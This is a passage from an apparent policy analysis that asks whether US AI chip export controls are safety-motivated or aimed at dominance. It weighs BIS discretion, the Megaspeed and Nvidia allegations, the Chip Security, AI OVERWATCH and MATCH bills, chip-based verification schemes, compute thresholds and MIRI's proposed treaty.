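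Owning such a chip would restrict a developer only if someone had the legal power to use the mechanism against that developer. The report presents the mechanisms mainly as a way to make export controls more effective and flexible, and as compatible with American technological leadership. The design could support a rule that binds everyone, but the proposal does not depend on one. Putting the same hardware in every chip is therefore not enough to pass the own-developer test.

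### Lack of authority or lack of will?

Defenders of the current controls can object that the asymmetry comes from the law rather than from anyone's motive. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports and certain related activities, but no general power over how American companies use their chips in the United States. Officials could be very worried about what American developers are building and still have no authority under that act to stop them.

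The November 2026 rule has a gap for Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States, which supports this objection. A government that wanted to hold back Chinese developers would have an obvious reason to close this gap, so the limits of export law may explain it better than any motive does. The government may also have wanted to keep business for American cloud companies. Either way, the rule leaves some Chinese developers unrestricted as well as American ones, which does not fit a pure attempt at dominance.

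The objection is much less convincing for the choices that BIS made within its powers. The act did not require BIS to exempt companies with American parents in the five newly licensed countries, to tie Chinese purchases of the H200 to American ones, or to delete the control on model weights. A lack of authority does not explain these decisions, though enforcement or commercial reasons may explain some of them.

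The US government could also act under laws other than export law. In September 2024 BIS proposed to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry, to require American developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The proposal carried out part of President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The rule would only have required information, and the act might not have supported a limit on training. But the rule would have placed a duty on American developers, and it came from the agency that administers the chip controls.

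Lack of legal authority explains the Biden administration's lighter treatment of American developers fairly well. The administration restricted Chinese access to chips under one law and then tried to impose at least a reporting duty on American developers under another. The explanation is weaker for the Trump administration, which revoked Biden's order and did not complete the reporting rule. President Trump has also opposed slowing American developers down, so there is little sign that he would restrain them if Congress gave him the power.

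A state's failure to bind its own developers would normally be weak evidence of a dominance motive, as the illustrative odds showed. The Trump administration's record is stronger evidence because the administration gave up a means of binding American developers and added advantages for American companies that export law did not require.

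## Who holds enforcement authority?

The authority test is whether one state has sole power to enforce a control, or whether others share or check that power. This matters because of the function creep Vipra warns about. A government with sole control of a system for stopping dangerous training runs can later use it for something else, such as winning a trade concession. This is harder if other parties must agree to rule changes, or can at least see how the government applies the rules.

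It also matters whether the check is domestic or international. Congress can stop a president from selling China a chip that most Americans would rather keep, but its members answer to American voters. If Congress and the president agree on a decision that harms a Malaysian cloud company, only a check that includes other countries can help the company.

### BIS's discretion

US law lets the Commerce Department block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, as The Standard explains. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review licence applications, but they answer to the same president. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the court review that other agencies face. An exporter that BIS turns down can appeal within the Commerce Department but can rarely challenge the refusal in court.

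Policy can therefore change quickly. Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to fall just below the export limits. Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban a few months later. The chip was no less dangerous by then. In December the administration agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200, on which the US Treasury would collect a 25% tariff. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, sees this as a break with the long-standing American position that security controls are not negotiable.

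In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. It had issued the rule only that September. The White House had announced the suspension as part of a trade truce with China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always write its own rules. Its announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for action for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees chip policy, wanted something less restrictive.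 Bessent prevailed hours before he and Trump left for Asia.

Officials with different aims argued before the rule came out, which could be seen as a kind of check, but the law does not require the president to side with the same officials next time. A president who feared a catastrophe could use this freedom to tighten the controls overnight, but other countries have no assurance that he would use it only for that.

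### The Megaspeed investigation

BIS can also choose which suspected violations to pursue. One example is the case of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

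This sequence does not prove that Nvidia's lawyers caused the handover. BIS can impose civil penalties, but only the Justice Department can prosecute a crime, so a serious smuggling case might have gone there anyway. Internal records showing that the agents objected to the handover would be better evidence of pressure. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage and criticism from Congress.

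By then the administration had also intervened on behalf of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had resigned on 12 November over personal relationships, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* (Tom's Guide) notes that nobody has publicly proven those ties, and Huang says he did not believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors. Huang told senators on 3 December that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with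 the export controls.

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren asking why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Representative Gregory Meeks has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the administration approved H200 sales. These are allegations, and the timing of the gift does not show that it influenced the approval. But when the same administration makes the rules, grants the licences and investigates violations, a company has to influence only that administration.

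### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon limit this discretion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators have agreed to put the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, who expected the final text within days.

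None of the three is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate failed to open debate on one, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both chambers still have to pass the final package, and Trump has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings predicts in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to this bill because he wants the military spending.

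### Who would receive the location data

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 in March 2026 to approve a version of the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on the options and a year to issue a final rule. After that, every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it.

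The mechanism does not have to be inside the chip. Periodic audits at the data centre, attestations by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks based on signals to a trusted server would all count. The Commerce Secretary would choose among them after consulting the public and the State, Defense and Energy departments, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

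The Commerce Department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could demand that information from anyone involved in designing, selling, shipping or guarding the chips. The March version would have required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but the June text lets the Commerce Department decide whether to require this. No foreign government would have a right to see the records, even for chips on its own territory.

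The June text does not direct the Commerce Department to cover chips inside the United States or to require kill switches, which would allow chips to be disabled remotely. But it does not forbid the department from requiring kill switches under its other powers. It also extends the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from ordinary court review to these new requirements.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the records should be compulsory because they could later help verify a treaty. To rely on them for that, other governments would need to be able to check that the records were complete. They would also want records of chips in American data centres, which this text does not require.

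### What Congress could block

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in chip exports like the one it has in arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. According to Khawam, that version would require the Commerce Department to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China or another country of concern. During that time, Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the sale. The department could not license more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells, for those countries at all.

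Lawmakers have since revised the ban on more powerful chips. According to a July report on the website of Senator Banks, one of the bill's main supporters, a Senate version had cut the ban from two years to 18 months (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Lau and colleagues described a later version with a permanent ban, but Eastland reports that the ban in the defence package would last at least 18 months.

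Congress's power to block individual sales is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so even voting together, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the similar law of 1976, none of which stopped a sale.

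Khawam thinks the more useful oversight of arms sales happens before the formal notice, when senior committee members can ask the State Department to hold a sale while they negotiate. That custom depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts a similar custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the bill's policy.

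Even an effective congressional check might not make the controls more safety-motivated. As first introduced, the U.S. House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have required the Commerce Department to certify that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers or America's advantage in installed computing power. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the bill under the title *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. American Compass, a conservative think tank, also appealed to "American dominance" when it asked congressional leaders to keep all three measures in the defence bill.

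Under these terms, Congress would stop a president from trading away the lead for revenue, but it could also stop him from relaxing the controls in return for a safety agreement with China. Khawam warns that a ban written into law can remain in force after the reasons for it are gone, because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

Companies can lobby Congress too. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded lawmakers to drop the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

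### Pressure on allies

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, many of which come from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Under the version introduced in the U.S. Congress, American officials would have to start asking allied governments for countrywide controls on these machines as soon as the act passed. A committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also calls for a presumption of denial for exports to key Chinese chip factories and a licence requirement for servicing their equipment. It gives officials 120 days to report on the diplomacy with allied governments.

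If the allies do not agree, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, officials would have 150 days to either certify that the allies had acted or publish rules extending American controls to the equipment. Eastland reports that negotiators have softened one provision, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

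FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the bill would put American toolmakers, which now face stricter rules, on an equal footing with allied ones. The group also wants to keep China from contesting American AI leadership. An allied government that adopted the controls would have some real authority, because it would run its own licensing system. But it would be negotiating over terms Congress had already written, knowing that the United States would act anyway if it refused.

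### China's questions about the H20

China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 suggests how other countries may react to a chip that one state can monitor. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, which are hidden ways for others to access or control it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May.

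Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer published a statement rejecting kill switches. The regulator released no technical evidence. Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Khawam thinks Beijing was more likely protecting Chinese chipmakers and pressing for better American chips than acting on a real security concern.

Even if Beijing was insincere, Nvidia had no easy way to disprove the accusation. A Chinese buyer could not inspect everything in the chip, and Beijing distrusted both Nvidia and Washington, so it had reason to doubt their assurances. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a related concern on behalf of American allies, arguing that compulsory location checks could make chips less secure for everyone who relies on them.

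Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. Its new requirement for some foreign cloud providers involves software called Fleet Intelligence, which can report chips' locations for US government audits. A customer in another country would have to trust Nvidia to limit the software to that purpose.

### Verifying training runs without a switch

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described a way for governments to check each other's training runs, in a paper called *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model made by DeepMind). The scheme is meant to show whether a developer has used a large number of chips to train a model in violation of agreed rules. It works roughly like this:

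1. Governments monitor the supply of AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large training run.
2. While a chip is in use, its firmware occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint identifies the weights without revealing them.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
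4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints. The developer has to show which training run produced each one.
5. The two sides repeat parts of that run on computers they both trust. If the results match the developer's record, inspectors can use the record to check whether the run followed the rules.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a share *f* of the chips were used in a forbidden run and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that they miss the run is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose a country uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips, the chance of missing it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that every chip used in the run still holds a usable fingerprint of it.

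Shavit designed the scheme to keep the developer's data and models confidential, but parts of it still needed research, including a reliable way to prove that a training record is genuine. People can also defeat technical safeguards, so inspectors could not rely on the chips alone.

The firmware in this scheme records what a chip has done but does not stop the chip from running. If inspectors find a violation, governments have to decide how to respond. Governments can also agree on new rules and change what inspectors look for, often without altering the chips.

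Shavit intended the scheme for governments enforcing rules at home as well as for international agreements, so it does not by itself pass the authority test. If Washington appointed all the inspectors and exempted American data centres, it could examine other countries' training runs without having its own examined. An agreement that let each side inspect the other would give both sides evidence they could check.

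### Who can sign a new rule?

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues set out in a series of papers in 2025, would let the hardware enforce rules as well as help to verify them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* belongs to that series. The design has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer puts the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure that protects them from tampering.
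2. The guarantee processor monitors how the AI chip is used and compares this with a set of rules stored as software.
3. Depending on the rules, it can allow a job, block it, or produce a signed statement about the job that outsiders can check. A rule might limit the computing power used to train a model, for example, or require a safety evaluation first.
4. To change the rules, someone sends the processor an update with the required digital signatures. It rejects an update without them.

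The researchers consider two kinds of international agreement. In one, the hardware helps countries prove they are keeping their promises, and governments respond if the proof is missing. In the other, the chips automatically enforce a set of international rules, which authorised parties can update. The second kind gives great power to whoever controls the signatures.

Dividing that power is technically possible, because a digital signature system can require several keys. Suppose that five governments hold one key each:

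| Keys needed for an update | Who can change the rules | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Any three governments | Any three governments |
| 4 of 5 | Any four governments | Any two governments |
| 5 of 5 | All five together | Any one government |

If three of the five keys are enough, the United States and two close allies could rewrite the rules for everyone. If all five are needed, China or the United States could block any change by itself. If four are needed, no single country could impose or block a change, but two together could still block one.

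The default when the governments cannot agree also matters. If the old rules stay in force, a country that likes them can keep them by refusing every update. If the chips stop working unless the governments renew a permit, a country that can block renewal can shut down everyone's chips. The same question arises for Representative Foster's proposed chip licence.

Vipra's objection about secret access applies here too. Sharing the keys would not be enough to share control, because a government with a hidden way to send updates could ignore the other key holders. Petrie and colleagues therefore want an open design that outsiders can audit, but other countries would also need to check that the factory followed it.

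### Nuclear inspections and the problem of delay

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs an inspection system that no single state controls. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. If a country breaks the rules, a board of 35 governments can report it to the United Nations Security Council. The inspectors cannot shut down a reactor, so the system is more like Shavit's scheme than like a chip that enforces rules automatically. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept the same inspections, which shows that countries can share authority over a control that does not bind all of them.

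Defenders of unilateral controls reply that shared authority is slow and open to vetoes. In February 2003, the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. A delay of three and a half years would make a chip control nearly useless if China's best models are only about half a year behind America's.

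Export controls have the same problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, makes decisions by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a new control on chips. A government that sincerely feared a catastrophe could reasonably act without Russia's consent.

But the United States has sometimes been slow when acting alone. BIS warned about Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in May 2025 and issued its rule on remote access 18 months later. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to make tracking compulsory, more than two and a half years after the bill was introduced.

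Governments could reduce the delay by letting one state act immediately, provided the measure expires unless a shared body approves it within, say, 90 days. A rival with a veto could still end the measure by blocking approval, so the body would need a voting rule that gives no single member a veto. The state that acted first would lose some control over how long the measure lasted, but it could still respond to an emergency.

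Keeping sole control of enforcement is fairly weak evidence of a dominance motive, because governments sincerely concerned with safety also worry about delay. Refusing to share information is harder to explain by a worry about delay. For example, the United States could let Malaysia see the location records of chips in Malaysian data centres without giving it any power to hold up a decision. The United States might still want to keep some records secret to protect a smuggling investigation, but that would not justify withholding all of them.

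## Are the triggers tied to catastrophic risk?

Every legal control has a trigger, a fact that makes it apply, such as a chip's speed or a buyer's nationality. The threshold test is whether the trigger singles out models able to cause mass harm (a catastrophic-risk threshold) or depends only on nationality and general computing power. A government that feared certain models would need to know what developers were training and on what scale, while one that wanted to hold back a rival would need to know only who the developers were and how many chips they had.

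### What triggers a US licence requirement

Whether a supplier needs a US licence for an AI chip depends on four things:

- The chip's performance, measured mainly by TPP and by processing power per unit of chip area.
- The destination. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries for which suppliers of advanced chips need a licence whoever the user is, up from about 40 before November 2026.
- The buyer's headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, if they are in Country Group D:5 or Macau.
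- The amount of computing power a foreign data centre provides to such companies remotely, if it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP.

None of these is a fact about a model, and the conditions on H200 sales to China don't concern models either. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory has to review the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States.

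The destination trigger is the furthest from a catastrophic-risk threshold because it applies to orders of any size in the five newly added countries. For example, a supplier will normally need a licence to sell a Brazilian university eight H100s for analysing medical scans, even though eight chips would take longer than a human lifetime to train a leading model.

The chip industry made a similar complaint about the Diffusion Rule. SIA, the trade association for American chipmakers, whose members wanted to sell more chips, objected that the rule controlled mainstream computing products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025). This was not quite fair, because the rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year. BIS deleted that exemption in November 2026 along with most of the rule.

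### Twelve million TPP in training time

The 12 million figure at least depends on scale, so it is worth comparing with the thresholds in AI safety laws. Those thresholds are set in total operations per training run, while TPP measures speed, but one can be converted into the other.

TPP is speed multiplied by bit length. Dividing 12 million by 16 therefore gives 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. That is the peak speed of 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar estimate of about 750. Chips rarely run at their peak, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% of peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, 758 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

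10²⁶ operations ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10.6 years

A run of 10²⁵ operations would take a tenth as long, or just over a year. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times.

California's and New York's AI safety laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's count includes later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

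President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety is a closer comparison, because it set a threshold for hardware as well as one of 10²⁶ operations for training. Companies had to report any cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, such a cluster would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so the two thresholds were consistent with each other. BIS's threshold of November 2026 is equivalent to 758 H100s, 133 times lower than the order's threshold for clusters, which is very low if the aim is to stop someone training a new frontier model from scratch.

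### A low threshold may be a cautious one

Running an existing frontier model can cause harm, as can training a new one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, refers to a level of computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. The harms it names include more effective weapons of mass destruction and targeted cyber-disruption.

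Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Generating each token (a word or part of one) takes roughly two operations for every parameter (a number learned in training) that the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips reach only 10% of their peak speed, 758 H100s could produce about 375,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 7,500 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. If the model can find software vulnerabilities by itself, that many copies could do a lot of damage.

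Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Someone who downloads a published model and retrains it to remove its safeguards might use 10²² operations, at a generous estimate, which 758 H100s would finish in about nine hours.

Even the figures for training a model from scratch become less reassuring over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would require about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. A company with 758 H100s could then reach it in under five months. The proposal also uses an estimate that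 DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the same chips could train a model on that scale in about five months.

BIS also counts computing power across linked data centres, which Holland & Knight describes as sites connected to operate as a single pooled resource. Otherwise, a company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites and join them for one training run. The provision fits a concern about training, because the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. It is less useful against harmful uses of finished models, because thousands of copies can run at unconnected sites, which on the plain wording count separately.

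A sincere safety regulator could therefore have chosen a number this low. The number alone is weak evidence for either motive. A calculation from BIS showing how it derived 12 million TPP from the harms it names would be much better evidence.

The customer's location is the more informative part of the trigger, because the amount of computing power matters only if the customer is based in a country the rule targets. A French company could rent 100,000 H100s in Malaysia to train the same model without triggering this requirement. For customers the rule does target, the threshold marks the point at which BIS wants to review the transaction. It doesn't cap what Chinese companies can have, since BIS may license more, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers.

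### Recommender systems and model weights

A rule aimed at dangerous models should leave harmless uses of the same chips alone. BIS exempted one such use, computing power for commercial recommender systems, which suggest or rank products and content for users of online shops and social media. According to Holland & Knight, the system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and the exemption requires a report to BIS. A data centre that also used the chips to train a language model would lose the exemption.

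The exemption is decent evidence that BIS tailored the rule to risk. Recommendations are central to the business of companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and competes with American social media firms. A government trying to damage Chinese technology companies in general would have had a good reason to restrict the chips that run recommendation systems. BIS's explanation was that these systems do not pose the same security threat. That also holds for most mass harms, since a program that recommends products can't help anyone design a pathogen.

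Commercial reasons could explain the exemption too. It preserves sales for American chipmakers and helps data centres keep customers in countries Washington wants to keep on its side. It also covers only one harmless use among many. A Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s to forecast the weather still needs its data centre's supplier to have a licence, even though its forecasts are no more useful for building a weapon than ByteDance's recommendations are. BIS may have picked the use that is easiest to define, or the one with the most influential customers.

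In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed a control that came much closer to passing the threshold test, along with a related foreign direct product rule that extended it overseas (National Law Review, 2026). The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 text of the Diffusion Rule, had added this control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. It applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, so its trigger was a fact about the model.

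The control had serious gaps. A developer could escape it by publishing the weights, which is worse for safety than exporting them to one customer. BIS had also never enforced it, so deleting it changed nothing in practice. Still, BIS could have kept the training threshold and repaired the rest. Deleting the whole control left the chip and data-centre controls, which depend on hardware and customers.

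This deletion is better evidence that the controls aren't tailored to catastrophic risk than that they are meant to secure dominance. A government determined to stay ahead would also want to keep its best models' weights out of foreign hands. The deletion makes more sense as relief for American AI companies, which can now install their models in foreign data centres without export licences for the weights.

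With the deleted control, BIS put a training threshold into export regulations in January 2025, which suggests it could do so again. This weakens an excuse officials might give for the current triggers, that they had no way to write a rule about dangerous models because export law usually works by product, destination and customer.

### Did computing power become the objective?

Gupta and Reddie think American policy made a mistake they call the "LLM Mirage", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. The mistake is believing that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it, and that restricting chips is therefore enough to prevent misuse.

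Biden's order, for example, justified its rules by citing the risk of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, but used the number of training operations to decide which models to cover. Gupta and Reddie argue that without a precise definition of the harm, "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective".

Computing power is a useful proxy for risk only if the two rise and fall together, and they do not always do so. Ukraine's armed forces use small AI models on processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese-made image dataset called *Zhousidun* can train a small model to recognise the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Researchers have also shown that drug-discovery software can generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them missing from official watchlists.

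The military examples show that chip controls will not stop a rival from building better weapons. They are less relevant to the fear that a very capable general model might escape human control, since a program that recognises ships will not do that. The chemical example is closer to catastrophic risk, and it is a problem for any safety case that relies on chip controls alone.

Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with export controls. That could mean that limits on chips don't work, or that BIS set its first limits too high. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, partly to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply.

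They propose defining the harm first instead. An AI system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately used it to do physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", or to make either much easier. A system that could already do any of these things would also count, whatever its developer intended. The definition doesn't depend on training compute, so a small specialised model could meet it, while a huge model with no credible misuse would not. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could find military targets would not meet it either.

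The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, would then design tests for particular dangers. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. A test for chemical weapons would require a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, because describing a nerve agent proves little. The tests would run on isolated government computers, so that companies could submit private models without exposing them. If a dangerous task proved possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds.

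A threshold set this way would respond to evidence of harm, as the threshold test requires. But testers need a finished model, and a chip control is supposed to stop a dangerous model before it is finished. Gupta and Reddie would get evidence sooner by testing continuously, and officials could extrapolate from older models to newer ones. If capabilities sometimes jump, though, a threshold based on last year's models could be too high.

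Their approach might also lead to more chip controls. If a dangerous task needs only mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to restrict hardware that universities and ordinary businesses use. This would add to the burden on poorer countries that Gupta and Reddie complain about. The department could avoid this only by accepting that export controls cannot stop some dangers and relying on other measures, such as screening orders for hazardous chemicals.

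The phrase "asymmetric advantage in conflict" is also a problem. A model that made Chinese missiles more accurate would meet the definition without threatening a catastrophe, and a control triggered by that capability would protect American military superiority. Whether a capability-based control is safety-motivated therefore depends partly on which capabilities the government measures.

Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to the tests, that companies with better access to the testing centre could gain an advantage, and that official tests might entrench a narrow idea of security. They argue that any role for computing power should follow from a definition of the harm, not that computing power is irrelevant.

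### A ban with no list of countries

MIRI's proposal goes the other way. It relies heavily on computing power, but it applies the same limits to developers everywhere. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. They published their draft agreement in November 2025, with these main limits:

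- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 hidden H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone planning a forbidden run would need many more chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

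| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Time to reach it with 758 H100s | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, approval and monitoring | 10²² operations | 9 hours | All developers in member countries |
| MIRI, ban | 10²⁴ operations | 39 days | All developers in member countries |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Just over a year | Developers that offer the model in the EU |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years | Developers subject to state law |
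| November 2026 rule | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | Threshold is about 758 H100s | Companies based in D:5 or Macau |

MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters is about 47 times lower than BIS's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting the limits too high could be disastrous. They are very unlikely to be trying to protect American companies, since they list the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. A low threshold can therefore reflect a sincere fear of catastrophe. The difference between the two designs is that MIRI's limits would restrict OpenAI as tightly as DeepSeek.

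The proposal treats countries differently in two ways. Members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, though a country can change its status by joining. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so other countries could be subject to the agreement's limits without having a seat on it.

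MIRI objects to a race for supremacy on safety grounds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a US national project to build advanced AI first and control its development unilaterally. They expect it to limit misuse by terrorists, but think it carries high risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of locking in a bad political order.

Limits that treat countries equally can still be unreasonable. A ban at 10²⁴ operations would forbid new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, and the agreement would also prohibit some research into better training methods. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would probably be fatal will find these restrictions far too severe. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. Their draft shows that chip controls can be written without a list of hostile countries, but a research institute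 gives up much less by proposing such limits than a government would by adopting them.

### When the danger lies in the developer

A model's danger depends partly on who uses it, and the threshold test may not seem to account for this. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist group could use the same biology model for opposite purposes. US officials might also reasonably fear that the Chinese or North Korean state would take a company's model and use it against the United States. BIS wrote the November rule with this risk in mind. Holland & Knight report that the rule can apply when a customer from a third country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

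This is a good reason to consider the developer as well as the model when the danger is deliberate misuse, but a weaker one when the danger is an accident. If a model escapes its developer's control, the developer's good intentions won't help, although careful testing beforehand might have. A trigger designed for accidents would depend on how carefully a developer tests its models and protects their weights.

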